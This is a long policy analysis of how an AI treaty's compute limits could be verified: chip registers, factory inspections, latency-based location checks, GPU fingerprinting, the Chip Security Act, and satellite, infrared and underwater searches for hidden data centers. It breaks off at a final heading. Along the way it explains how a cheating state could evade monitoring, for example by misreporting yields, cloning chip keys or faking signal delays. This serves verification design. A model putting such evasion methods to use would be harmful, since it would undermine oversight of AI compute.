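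Data centers fall between missile silos and fermenters, two extremes that the article takes from Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, fixed and fairly easy to recognize from a distance. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. A large cluster is easier to recognize than a fermenter, but it may serve a chatbot, an intelligence agency and a weapons program at once. A rival monitoring one could learn how quickly the country can mobilize computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites support national security.

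The article is about monitoring training runs, which would expose more secrets than counting chips would. But even a register of chips and their addresses could help an enemy choose targets.

The usual reply is that the host can manage access. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask inspectors to choose a number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. New START inspectors chose which missile to check, and the host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. In a data center, the host could similarly cover screens and network equipment and let inspectors read serial numbers, as long as the inspectors chose the racks.

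The War on the Rocks article calls for monitoring to have "filterability", meaning that the evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else, and that the inspected party can check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A promise that inspectors will ignore what they don't need would not meet this standard. For a chip count, a party could submit its register with every entry encrypted and unlock only the entries that the inspectors select. But the verifier could then no longer directly compare the whole register with the chipmakers' shipment lists, which is one of its better ways of noticing chips that the party left out.

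The author says one can only guess whether filtering would work against a determined government, and warns that AI could make the problem worse. Better analysis helps a verifier find violations, but also helps the verifier extract secrets from harmless-looking data. Figures on how many chips are available and how often they fail could reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. The host also has to consider what a rival might infer from the same records in ten years, with much better tools.

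Governments have to decide how much access they will trade for how much certainty. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some of the doubtful sites. If there had been 100 doubtful tremors a year, seven inspections would have covered 7 percent of them. According to the article, both numbers reflected political judgments about how much uncertainty was acceptable, not technical calculations. The two sides also disagreed about other issues, including how the inspections would work, and never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that would have required inspectors on the ground.

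## Tracking new chips from factory to data center

A verifier can record the history of new chips as it happens, instead of reconstructing it later as it must for chips that companies have already sold. If every new chip goes into a register at the factory, and someone checks on it until it is destroyed, the verifier no longer has to estimate output from revenue and prices.

### Few factories to watch

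Scher and Thiergart put the number of plants that make cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) similarly reports that fewer than two dozen plants could make chips with features below 14 nanometers in 2023. A verifier could station inspectors at all of them and ignore nearly all of the rest of the industry. Data center AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2023, according to an estimate cited in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

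The later stages of production are also bottlenecks. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, have made nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. Joining the memory to the die takes advanced packaging equipment, which has been scarce enough to limit the output of finished chips. To make chips in secret, a party would need a hidden supply of dies, memory and packaging.

The concentration of chip production helps less when one of the parties owns the plants. China makes many of its own AI chips, so an American verifier would need access to Chinese factories, which are full of trade secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors use cameras, inventory audits and staff interviews to check that a plant has the capacity it claims and isn't making or shipping undeclared chips.

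They also think that tracking key equipment could probably prevent covert production for years. Their example is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon and come only from the Dutch company ASML. But Huawei's recent chips are made with older lithography machines, and there are many more of those to track.

### From wafer to server

A chain of custody for new chips might combine the register that Scher and Thiergart propose with Avellar's checks on shipping documents:

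1. The plant reports every silicon wafer it processes. Inspectors compare the total with its deliveries of blank wafers.
2. The plant tests the dies on each wafer and destroys the failures while inspectors watch.
3. The packaging company reports how many dies and memory stacks it received and how many finished chips it made.
4. The chipmaker enters each chip in the register with its serial number and the public half of its built-in key.
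5. The server assembler records which chips went into which server, and inspectors seal the crates.
6. The buyer confirms delivery. Inspectors compare a random sample of deliveries with the bills of lading, customs filings and warehouse logs.
7. The data center installs the server, and each chip answers its first location check.
8. The owner reports every later move, sale, repair and scrapping.

Cheating is probably easiest at the second step, because a plant can report good dies as failures. Suppose each wafer yields 42 working dies, so 24,000 wafers produce about a million chips. If the plant reports only 38 per wafer, it can divert 96,000 dies, almost as many as the 100,000 undeclared chips in the running example. An inspector couldn't easily dismiss the lower figure, because yields differ between designs and improve with practice.

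Memory deliveries provide a cross-check. If each chip needs six memory stacks, those 96,000 dies need 576,000, and the memory makers' records should show the extra deliveries. The check fails if the party also controls a memory maker or if the chip keeps its memory on the die, as a few designs do.

After leaving the factory, chips pass through many more companies. Avellar names three large distributors, TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but below them are numerous small resellers around the world. Following every chip through this network wouldn't be feasible with documents alone. Avellar rates document checks as the least effective way to confirm a chip's location, because companies can forge papers or hide behind shell companies. A register helps because the seller remains responsible for a chip until the buyer confirms receipt. A missing confirmation would show up within weeks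 instead of years.

Chips on their way to a data center are still hard to check. If a party receives 40,000 chips a month and takes three months to install them, about 120,000 registered chips are in crates at any time. That is more than the undeclared stock in the example, so the verifier would need to inspect the crates and set a deadline for each chip's first reply.

### Why track chips and not buildings

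A verifier could instead look for data centers and count the chips inside. Scher and Thiergart recommend using both methods but relying mainly on chip tracking, for three reasons.

A violator may not need a conspicuous building, because it could split a training run across sites. For example, 100,000 H100s could work in 20 clusters of 5,000, each drawing about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. According to a 2023 estimate, about 500 data centers worldwide already had capacities above 10 megawatts. The amount of computing chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continues, a cluster with the same computing power will need only about 1.5 megawatts after three years.

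Most data centers have nothing to do with AI. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of the industry's power went to other work. AI's share has probably grown since then, but a rule covering every large data center would still bring inspectors into buildings with no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks.

The last reason is that a party has to get its chips from one of a few factories, even though it can build a data center almost anywhere.

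These arguments are persuasive for new chips. For older ones without a record, the verifier may have to look for the buildings after all.

### How location verification works

Once a chip is running, the verifier can check roughly where it is without visiting, using the fact that signals can't travel faster than light.

The verifier runs servers, called landmarks, at known locations. A landmark opens an encrypted connection to the chip, sends a random number (the challenge) for the chip to sign with its built-in key, and measures how long the signed reply takes. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't record a reply and reuse it later.

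Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. The signal has to go out and back, so each millisecond of round trip allows a distance of at most 100 kilometers:

*d* ≤ 100 × (*T* − *p*)

Here *d* is the distance in kilometers, *T* the measured time in milliseconds and *p* the shortest time in which the chip could sign the challenge. If the verifier allows 2 milliseconds for signing but the owner finds a way to sign in 0.5, the chip can be 150 kilometers farther away than the calculated distance.

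The reply time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance. A reply that takes 10 milliseconds could come from 1,000 kilometers away, or from next door over a slow connection. The owner can add delay to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light.

### A case with three servers

Suppose three landmarks form a triangle with sides of 600 kilometers, and a party declares a chip at a data center in the middle, 346 kilometers from each. After subtracting the signing time, each landmark measures a delay of 4 milliseconds, so the chip must be within 400 kilometers of each one.

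| Landmarks used | Area in which the chip could be |
|---|---|
| One | 503,000 square kilometers |
| Two | 73,000 square kilometers |
| Three | 13,000 square kilometers |

With all three, the chip can be at most about 91 kilometers from the declared data center. That is precise enough to tell most countries apart, but not to identify a building.

Now suppose the party secretly moves the chip 500 kilometers, to a place on the far side of the first landmark. The chip is then only 154 kilometers from that landmark, so the party can delay the reply to match the expected 4 milliseconds. But the chip is 737 kilometers from each of the other two landmarks, and a signal through fiber needs at least 7.4 milliseconds to reach either one and return. That is longer than the expected time, and the party can't shorten it, so the move is detected.

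In practice, cables take detours and network traffic delays signals. If each route in the example were 1.5 times as long as the straight line, the honest chip would take about 5.2 milliseconds to reply, and the three landmarks could place it only within about 250 kilometers of the declared site. O'Gara and colleagues describe methods that make the estimate more precise by correcting for typical detours and traffic. But with these corrections, a party that rents a direct private cable can reply faster than the typical time and make its chip appear closer to a landmark than it is.

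Signals can beat even the limit for fiber if they travel by radio. Radio signals move through air at almost 300,000 kilometers per second, about 50% faster than light in ordinary fiber. A verifier worried about a straight chain of radio links should allow 150 kilometers per millisecond of round-trip delay. In the example, the possible area would then extend to the landmarks.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators treat a slow reply as suspicious and, if it can't rule out a forbidden location, assume the chip is there. This guards against deliberately added delay, but a busy network would sometimes put an honest owner under suspicion. They recommend using many landmarks and repeating measurements, partly because an attacker could also tamper with a landmark's clock or flood it with traffic.

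The network would cost very little compared with the chips. Avellar puts the cost at under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. Ansari puts it at less than $1 million in total over several years for "several dozen" landmarks. Both cite the same 2024 report by Brass and Aarne, so at least one of them may have misread it.

### What exists so far

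Avellar reports that researchers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100, but gives no figures for its accuracy. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The software was due to appear first on Blackwell chips, and customers could choose whether to use it.

At the end of November 2026, Nvidia said that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are for US government audits (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The requirement could provide the first large test of remote tracking, but it doesn't cover chips inside the United States or from other makers. China would also have little reason to trust measurements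 from an American company's servers.

### Identifying a chip without a key

All of this assumes that the response comes from the right chip. A party that extracts a chip's private key can load it onto an ordinary computer, leave the computer at the declared site and take the chip elsewhere. Nvidia didn't design its security features to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. Specialists can sometimes read secrets from a chip with ion beams or laser microscopes.

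*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying a GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes) by tiny manufacturing differences. A program makes many parts of the chip race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they reach it, which varies from chip to chip. Each test starts from a number called a seed, which changes the timing of the race, so a party can't reuse its answer to an earlier test.

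Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s and ran the program 10 times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs as the chip's registered fingerprint and tried to identify the chip from the other two. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. When they used the better match from two runs, they identified every chip correctly, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 percent. In a separate test on eight chips, 16 seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

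These are good results for a first attempt, but 24 chips is a very small sample. At an error rate of 1.2 percent, a check of 100,000 honest chips would raise about 1,200 false alarms. Even with paired runs, the same check could raise 1,500, because the sample is too small to rule out an error rate of 1.5 percent. No one yet knows whether a chip's fingerprint stays the same as it ages, heats up or moves to another data center.

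A bigger obstacle is that each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which a landmark has to subtract before it can calculate a distance. If the party makes the program 1 percent faster, it gains 29 milliseconds, enough for the chip to be 2,900 kilometers farther away than it appears. Running a quick location check separately from the fingerprint test wouldn't solve this, because a decoy could answer the location check itself and forward the fingerprint test to the real chip. Tee and Happel say that the running time must be consistent and hard to shorten, but their experiment tested identification, not distance measurement.

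Registration would also take time. Testing each chip once a week for five years, with a new seed every time, would require about 260 seeds. At eight runs per seed, the factory would spend about 1.7 hours registering each chip. Daily tests would raise that to almost 12 hours.

### Hardware the verifier does not trust

Extracting keys in a laboratory is slow if each chip needs separate treatment, because a party hiding 100,000 chips this way would have to extract 100,000 keys. But if the manufacturer secretly keeps a copy of every key, it can make as many decoys as it likes. An American verifier would worry about this with Huawei's chips, and China could worry about it with Nvidia's.

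Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with features built into chips, and warn that insecure chips may need replacing. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the parties examine each other's designs and test finished chips. They also describe a small secure processor that the parties could add to existing chips. It would share a sealed case with the AI chip and disable the chip if anyone opened the case. Because this processor can be much simpler than an AI chip, they estimate that it would take one to two years to develop and another year to make and install. Inspectors would still need physical access to every chip once, so the device doesn't help with hidden chips.

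### When a chip does not answer

Besides stored and broken chips, a challenge gets no answer from any that are switched off or cut off from the internet for security, as some military chips would be. To turn the replies it does get into an upper bound, the verifier also has to account for the rest:

stock ≤ chips that answer + silent chips that the party could have + unregistered chips

Suppose the register lists 1,000,000 chips for a party, and 950,000 of them respond from plausible places. Of the other 50,000, inspectors find 30,000 in sealed storage and confirm that the party destroyed 10,000. The remaining 10,000 could be broken or running in a hidden data center with no connection to the landmarks. The party therefore holds at most 990,000 registered chips, unless it has obtained some that went missing elsewhere.

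The number stops being useful if a party can simply say that its silent chips are broken, because it can then disconnect 10,000 more every year. A sensible rule would count each silent chip toward the cap until the party shows it to inspectors or proves that it was destroyed, so that disconnecting a chip frees no room under the cap. Chips that need a regularly renewed permit to run would be a stronger option, but they require new hardware and give whoever issues the permits a lot of power over other countries' computers.

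Rules for chips that fail to reply can't cover unregistered chips, because the verifier doesn't know to expect a reply from them. The bound on how many chips a party holds therefore depends on the factory inspections that are supposed to get every new chip into the register, and on separate evidence about older chips.

### What could be ready within a year

Avellar's report, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published in August 2026, covers methods the United States could introduce in about a year to enforce its export controls. To check where chips are, it adds document checks and delay-based location verification to the inspections and random requests described earlier. It rates random requests and location verification as highly effective, the same rating it gives on-site inspections. It also proposes a central register of chips' serial numbers and owners, which would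 make the random requests possible.

The ratings reflect Avellar's judgment, not tests. "High" is supposed to mean that even state-backed groups would find a method hard to evade, yet Avellar also explains how a party could defeat location verification with private cables or by taking over a landmark. The rating is probably fair for a smuggler reselling a few thousand chips for profit. For a government prepared to spend billions on cheating, Scher and Thiergart's estimate of two to four years for location tracking looks more realistic. Ansari similarly rates software-based tracking as achievable in the near term but says versions with strong protection against tampering still need research.

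A lack of money and staff could also delay tracking. Avellar says BIS, the US export control agency, is short of both and relies on outdated technology. The government has requested $450 million for BIS for 2027, but Avellar doesn't expect that to close the gap. Avellar's report therefore gives much of the work to chipmakers and private auditors, whom a foreign government might not accept as neutral.

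### The Chip Security Act

U.S. law may soon require some of this. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require security measures for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's unnamed sources. The act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for about half a century.

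The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose between location verification and "periodic on-site audits or inventories", according to the House committee text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). The House committee on competition with China presented the bill as requiring location verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that an owner can move chips before an inspection it expects, and that nothing in the wording requires surprise visits. The department could also waive some of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

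The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm his account. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence for some customers suggests that Foster was right about basic tracking, though it doesn't show that the software could withstand a determined government.

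In the March version, the department has up to a year after the bill becomes law to introduce the basic requirement and to write a rule on reporting chips whose security measures can't confirm that nobody has diverted them. Under that rule, a chip that doesn't respond would at least have to be reported. Stronger measures might not become compulsory for about four years.

The most useful provision for a treaty may be an optional one that lets the department record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman argues that this record should be compulsory because a treaty verifier could use it later. Even then, it would leave out chips that American companies buy and use at home, which a rival would also want to count.

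### How long the old chips last

Tracking new chips does not reduce the number of old ones. Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The table counts all of them as untracked and every chip made afterward as registered. The last column is based on the assumptions that the stock doubles and 5 percent of the old chips fail each year.

| Times the stock has doubled | Total stock | Untracked, if none fail | Untracked share | Untracked, if 5 percent fail each year |
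|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 20 million | 100% | 20 million |
| 1 | 40 million | 20 million | 50% | 19 million |
| 2 | 80 million | 20 million | 25% | 18 million |
| 3 | 160 million | 20 million | 12.5% | 17 million |

Each time the total stock of chips doubles, the untracked share halves, but the number of untracked chips hardly changes. Old chips therefore soon matter less for the balance of computing power between rivals, but they matter as much as before for the risk of a secret training run.

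There is little data on how long AI chips last. The two annual failure rates given earlier are 0.45 percent at a supercomputing center and 5 percent for A100s in heavy use. At the lower rate, 98 percent of the old chips would still work after five years and 96 percent after ten. At the higher rate, 77 percent would still work after five years and 60 percent after ten. Neither rate covers ten-year-old chips, which may fail much more often.

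Owners usually replace chips before they break, because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. Large cloud companies generally spread the cost of a server over five or six years in their accounts. That period is a guide to how long a chip is worth running commercially, but a government with a secret project might keep using it for longer.

The untracked share of chips falls more slowly if an agreement caps the total stock. It falls quickly in the table only because the stock keeps doubling. If an agreement froze the stock at 20 million and parties bought new chips only to replace the 5 percent that failed each year, 77 percent of all chips would still be untracked after five years. The parties could reduce that share faster by allowing a new chip only in exchange for an old one that inspectors had seen destroyed, though a party would probably hand in its known chips first and keep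 any hidden ones.

Starting registration one doubling later would also raise the number of untracked chips from 20 million to 40 million. This is a reason to start with a simple register and add better hardware later. Ansari cites an estimate that more ambitious features, such as meters that record how much computing a chip does, would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to reach enough chips.

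## Searching for undeclared data centers

Chips sold before any register existed may stay untracked for years, so the verifier also has to look for buildings where they might be running. A working data center is hard to hide because its chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which the site has to release. But smaller sites give off much weaker signs.

### What gives a data center away

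| Sign | How a verifier could detect it | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers and chillers | Satellite or aircraft images | Large offices, hospitals, hotels |
| Steady heat | Infrared images | Industry that runs day and night |
| Steady power use | Utility records | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, cold stores |
| Construction | Repeated satellite images | Warehouses, factories |
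| Deliveries of specialized equipment | Suppliers' records | Declared data centers |
| Vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions | Sensors near the site | Other heavy machinery |

Satellites are the easiest of these methods to use against an uncooperative country, because using them requires nobody's permission. Aircraft take sharper pictures, and from an angle, but a country can close its airspace.

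Scher and Thiergart suggest that infrared satellites, which measure heat, might pick out a working data center because its temperature hardly changes between day and night. They doubt that satellites could tell an AI data center from any other kind.

Utility records could reveal a site whose power use barely changes around the clock, but many legitimate customers, such as cryptocurrency mines, have the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. The verifier also needs the utility's cooperation, and a party can avoid the grid by generating its own power.

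Ground sensors can pick up the vibration of compressors and fans, even those in an underground data center, but someone has to place the sensors near the site. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider them useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a whole country. The two also expect monitoring internet traffic to help little, because most of the data in a training run never leaves the building.

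Suppliers may also know about a site that nobody has declared. Baker and colleagues point out that data centers need many specialized components besides chips, so suppliers' public statements and private documents could lead a verifier to a hidden one.

### Two sites seen from above

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests what ordinary satellite photographs can show at two known sites. At a resolution of 50 centimeters, an analyst can usually pick out the main halls, substations, rows of backup generators and the large round fans of cooling towers, but cannot see the computers inside.

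One of the sites is a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that work had begun, and satellite images from that week are consistent with this. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. But a satellite image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was still not quite complete in August.

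The earliest image is more discouraging for anyone searching for a hidden site. Taken in May 2024, five months before the announcement, it shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units, and nothing about them suggests a data center.

The other site is Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, which has capacity for 200,000 chips. Analysts counted its cooling equipment and estimated that it could support 200 to 500 megawatts, a range that includes the published figure of 300. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that is enough for about 143,000 to 357,000 H100s. The range for this one building spans about 214,000 chips, more than twice the 100,000 undeclared chips in the running example.

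Colossus also shows that a party generating power on site risks detection. In spring 2025, photographs taken from an airplane showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI's permits covered only 15. A satellite image from October shows 12.

In both cases the analyst knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists report says satellite photographs are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings can be too generic. It focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, since smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and lack the distinctive equipment. It calls automated detection "primarily conceptual at present".

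Tools for finding undeclared data centers are improving. In March 2026, the satellite company SatVu launched an infrared satellite with a resolution of 3.5 meters, which should be enough to show heat from individual buildings, though the report does not test this. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab led work on a global set of satellite images with heavy construction marked on them, for developing programs that search large areas automatically. Such a program could list new building sites, but it would still need a way to distinguish data centers from other construction.

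Satellites have many chances to photograph a data center during construction, since most take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening. Pictures of the open foundations can show where the racks will go. A verifier that archives images of a whole country can return to them years later when it gets a tip. But commercial images cost at least $15 per square kilometer, so one pass over China's 9.6 million square kilometers would cost at least $144 million. Governments with their own satellites would not pay that price, but they would still have to examine the pictures.

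Open-source researchers have found secret military construction before. In 2021 they discovered 320 new missile silos in China (Korda 2026, *Eyes in the Sky*). A data center is harder to identify than a silo, which has only one plausible use, because many other kinds of buildings are also large and plain with flat roofs.

### What a survey of known sites found

Epoch AI has made the largest public attempt to locate AI data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it has identified facilities housing about 3 million H100-equivalents, or 15 percent of the 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025.

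Epoch looked for the largest sites it could confirm from public sources, so the other 85 percent are not necessarily hidden. It learns of a site from news, rumors or existing databases, and says it then studies the site mainly through satellite images, permits and company statements. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch warns that it will miss some obscure sites entirely, and that the many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing power.

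We can therefore infer very little from the 15 percent figure about how well a determined search would do. A government could locate many more of the declared chips by asking their owners. But a survey like Epoch's would probably miss a site that has never appeared in news reports, permits or databases.

Even at a known site, estimating the number of chips depends on information from inside the industry. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a data center in Nebraska holds 199,000 H100-equivalents and supplies its computers with 237 megawatts. By the third quarter of 2028, Epoch expects its electrical power to rise by two thirds, to 395 megawatts, and its computing power to more than quadruple, to 904,000 H100-equivalents. An observer who measured only the electrical power, and didn't know that Google had installed newer chips, would miss most of the increase in computing power.

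### Why hidden sites are the weakest point

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three sub-problems:

- **Preventing escape from the control regime.** Monitored data centers must not break the rules.
- **Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition.** Every new chip above the agreement's threshold must go to a monitored data center.
- **Detecting hidden capacity.** The verifier must find all the existing chips that are outside the regime.

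Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether each problem can still be solved as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. As a last resort, the verifier can cut the power to monitored data centers. It can also halt production of new chips, because only a handful of companies make the essential parts and machines. Secret chip factories might become practical if a violation needed only a few chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect these factories to remain easier to find than the data centers they supply.

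A verifier can't switch off a data center it doesn't know about, so shutdown isn't available as a last resort against hidden capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden capacity will be the first sub-problem to become unmanageable. Yet two of the eight proposals they compare include no method for detecting hidden sites.

Their argument is convincing, but they assume that the parties successfully carry out the rest of the regime, and they don't model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. If new chips can leak out of Chinese or American factories, the verifier has to keep searching throughout the agreement.

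### How detection fades with size

Koopmanschap and Barten assess sites of four sizes, assuming about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | If nobody hides the site | If the party hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large plant | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but the verifier can't rule it out |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable | The verifier can't rule it out |
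| 1,000 | 1 MW | Ordinary air-cooled chillers | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units | No distinctive exterior | No distinctive exterior |

The drop between 10,000 and 1,000 H100-equivalents comes mainly from the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling equipment usually found at much larger buildings. A row of big cooling towers beside a small building is therefore suspicious, since in the United States 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones.

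Cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would more likely have chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container, with air-conditioning units like those on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

The number of similar sites also grows as the data centers being sought get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The first range is probably too low because it misses many corporate and Chinese data centers. A verifier using electricity records would also have to consider every other customer with a steady load.

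As chips become more efficient, a site below these limits can also hold more computing power. At Google's Omaha site, 10 megawatts of server power supports about 8,400 H100-equivalents today. The same power would support about 23,000 at the efficiency Epoch projects for 2028.

### The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit

The claim that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts rests on one open analysis. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that identifies data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts).

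Four misses are too few to show that the detection limit is 10 megawatts. The sample apparently included no data centers between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program might start to fail at 4 megawatts or at 9.

The perfect score for large sites is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of sites in the sample. If 20 of them were large, the program could have found them all and still have a true miss rate of up to 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 100 large sites, the limit would be 3 percent. They also don't report how often the program mistook other buildings for data centers, which matters because a program could find every data center by labeling every building as one.

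Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis. They argue that it shows detection is possible at 10 megawatts, but not that smaller sites are undetectable, since intelligence agencies may have better methods. Their argument is fair, but the analysis doesn't show that satellites could find a 10-megawatt site somewhere in a large country, which is much harder than recognizing one in a picture. The Federation of American Scientists' doubts are about this kind of search. For now, 10 megawatts is best treated as an optimistic limit for sites that nobody is trying to hide.

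Deliberate concealment is even less well studied. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a verifier can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they stress that this range is very uncertain. If they are right, the verifier in the running example couldn't use satellites and sensors to exclude 100,000 undeclared chips with full confidence, even if all the chips were in one building.

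### A thousand false alarms

Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings large enough to hold a hidden cluster, and one of them does. A program examines images of all of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the buildings without a cluster, which produces about 1,000 false alarms. Even if the program also flags the right building, any given alarm has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct.

Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 20 challenge inspections a year. At that rate, inspectors would need 50 years to visit all 1,000 sites. To produce only 20 false alarms, the program would need an error rate of 0.02 percent.

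Analysts would review the images before anyone asked for an inspection. At two hours per alarm, one analyst would need 2,000 hours, or about a year, to review the whole list. The important number is therefore how many alarms remain after careful review, and nobody has published that figure.

Electricity records could shorten the list further. If only 5 percent of buildings without undeclared chips have a steady load, checking the records should reduce 1,000 false alarms to 50. But this holds only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 buildings are ordinary data centers, cryptocurrency mines and cold stores. They all have big cooling systems and steady loads, so both tests would flag them. Adding 5 percent of the other 700 leaves 335 false alarms.

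The most useful way to shorten the list may be to have the party also declare its ordinary data centers and other large, steady users of power. Inspectors could then concentrate on buildings that match the pattern and have no declared use that would explain it. The party would give up some secrecy but would need fewer visits from foreign inspectors.

### Under the ground and under the sea

A party could also try to put a data center underground, where satellites can't see it. Scher and Thiergart note that governments already use geophysical sensors to detect underground construction. The site would still need some connection to the surface to bring in power and release heat, but that connection might look like part of a mine or another ordinary project.

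Underwater sites have had more detailed study. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 megawatts of power and 75 to 100 sealed containers on the seabed.

Nobody has built anything close to that. Microsoft's largest underwater test ran off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. It had 864 servers and no AI chips, and used 240 kilowatts. The Chinese company Highlander operates commercial underwater containers off Hainan, each with roughly 400 servers.

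Power and cooling would be manageable in an underwater data center, but maintenance would be the main obstacle. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have about 47 interruptions a day. On land, technicians can clean a fiber or reseat a connector within hours. Underwater, the operator would have to raise the container or install a lot of spare equipment in advance. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a state willing to accept heavy costs and delays could run such a data center.

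Once the site was running, its heat would be surprisingly hard to detect. The average rise in water temperature is roughly

Δ*T* = *P* / (*C* × *v* × *w* × *h*)

where *P* is the heat released in watts, *C* the heat that a cubic meter of water absorbs per degree, *v* the speed of the current, *w* the width of the site and *h* the depth of water that mixes with the heat. For 200 megawatts, a current of 0.17 meters per second, a width of 100 meters and a mixing depth of 10 meters, the rise is about 0.3°C. Sea temperatures naturally vary by at least that much, and coastal currents are usually faster, which makes the rise even smaller. In nearly still water, such as a lake, the authors estimate a rise of 0.7 to 2.4°C, which would be much easier to notice.

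Sound travels farther, and underwater microphones might detect the steady hum that the transformers would produce, at 100 or 120 hertz, from 5 to 20 kilometers away. But a country's territorial sea extends 22 kilometers from its coast, so the verifier would generally need permission to place the microphones, or would have to place them secretly. Ships, offshore platforms and wind farms also hum at these frequencies, so the verifier would probably have to send an underwater vehicle with sonar to confirm that the source was a data center.

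The best time to catch an underwater site is during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the heavy power cables that a site this large would need. Few shipyards can make the pressure-resistant hulls. A verifier could watch these ships and shipyards by satellite, but would miss any cable laid before the monitoring began. It would have more chances to find the site later, because ships would have to keep returning to the same place for repairs.

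Teague and colleagues think underground sites and data centers disguised as ordinary industrial buildings are easier for a violator than data centers on the seabed, because workers can reach the equipment and deliveries attract little attention. Their paper compares these options only briefly, but the reasoning is sound. A verifier with a limited budget should prioritize industrial estates over the seabed.

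### Spreading the chips over many small sites

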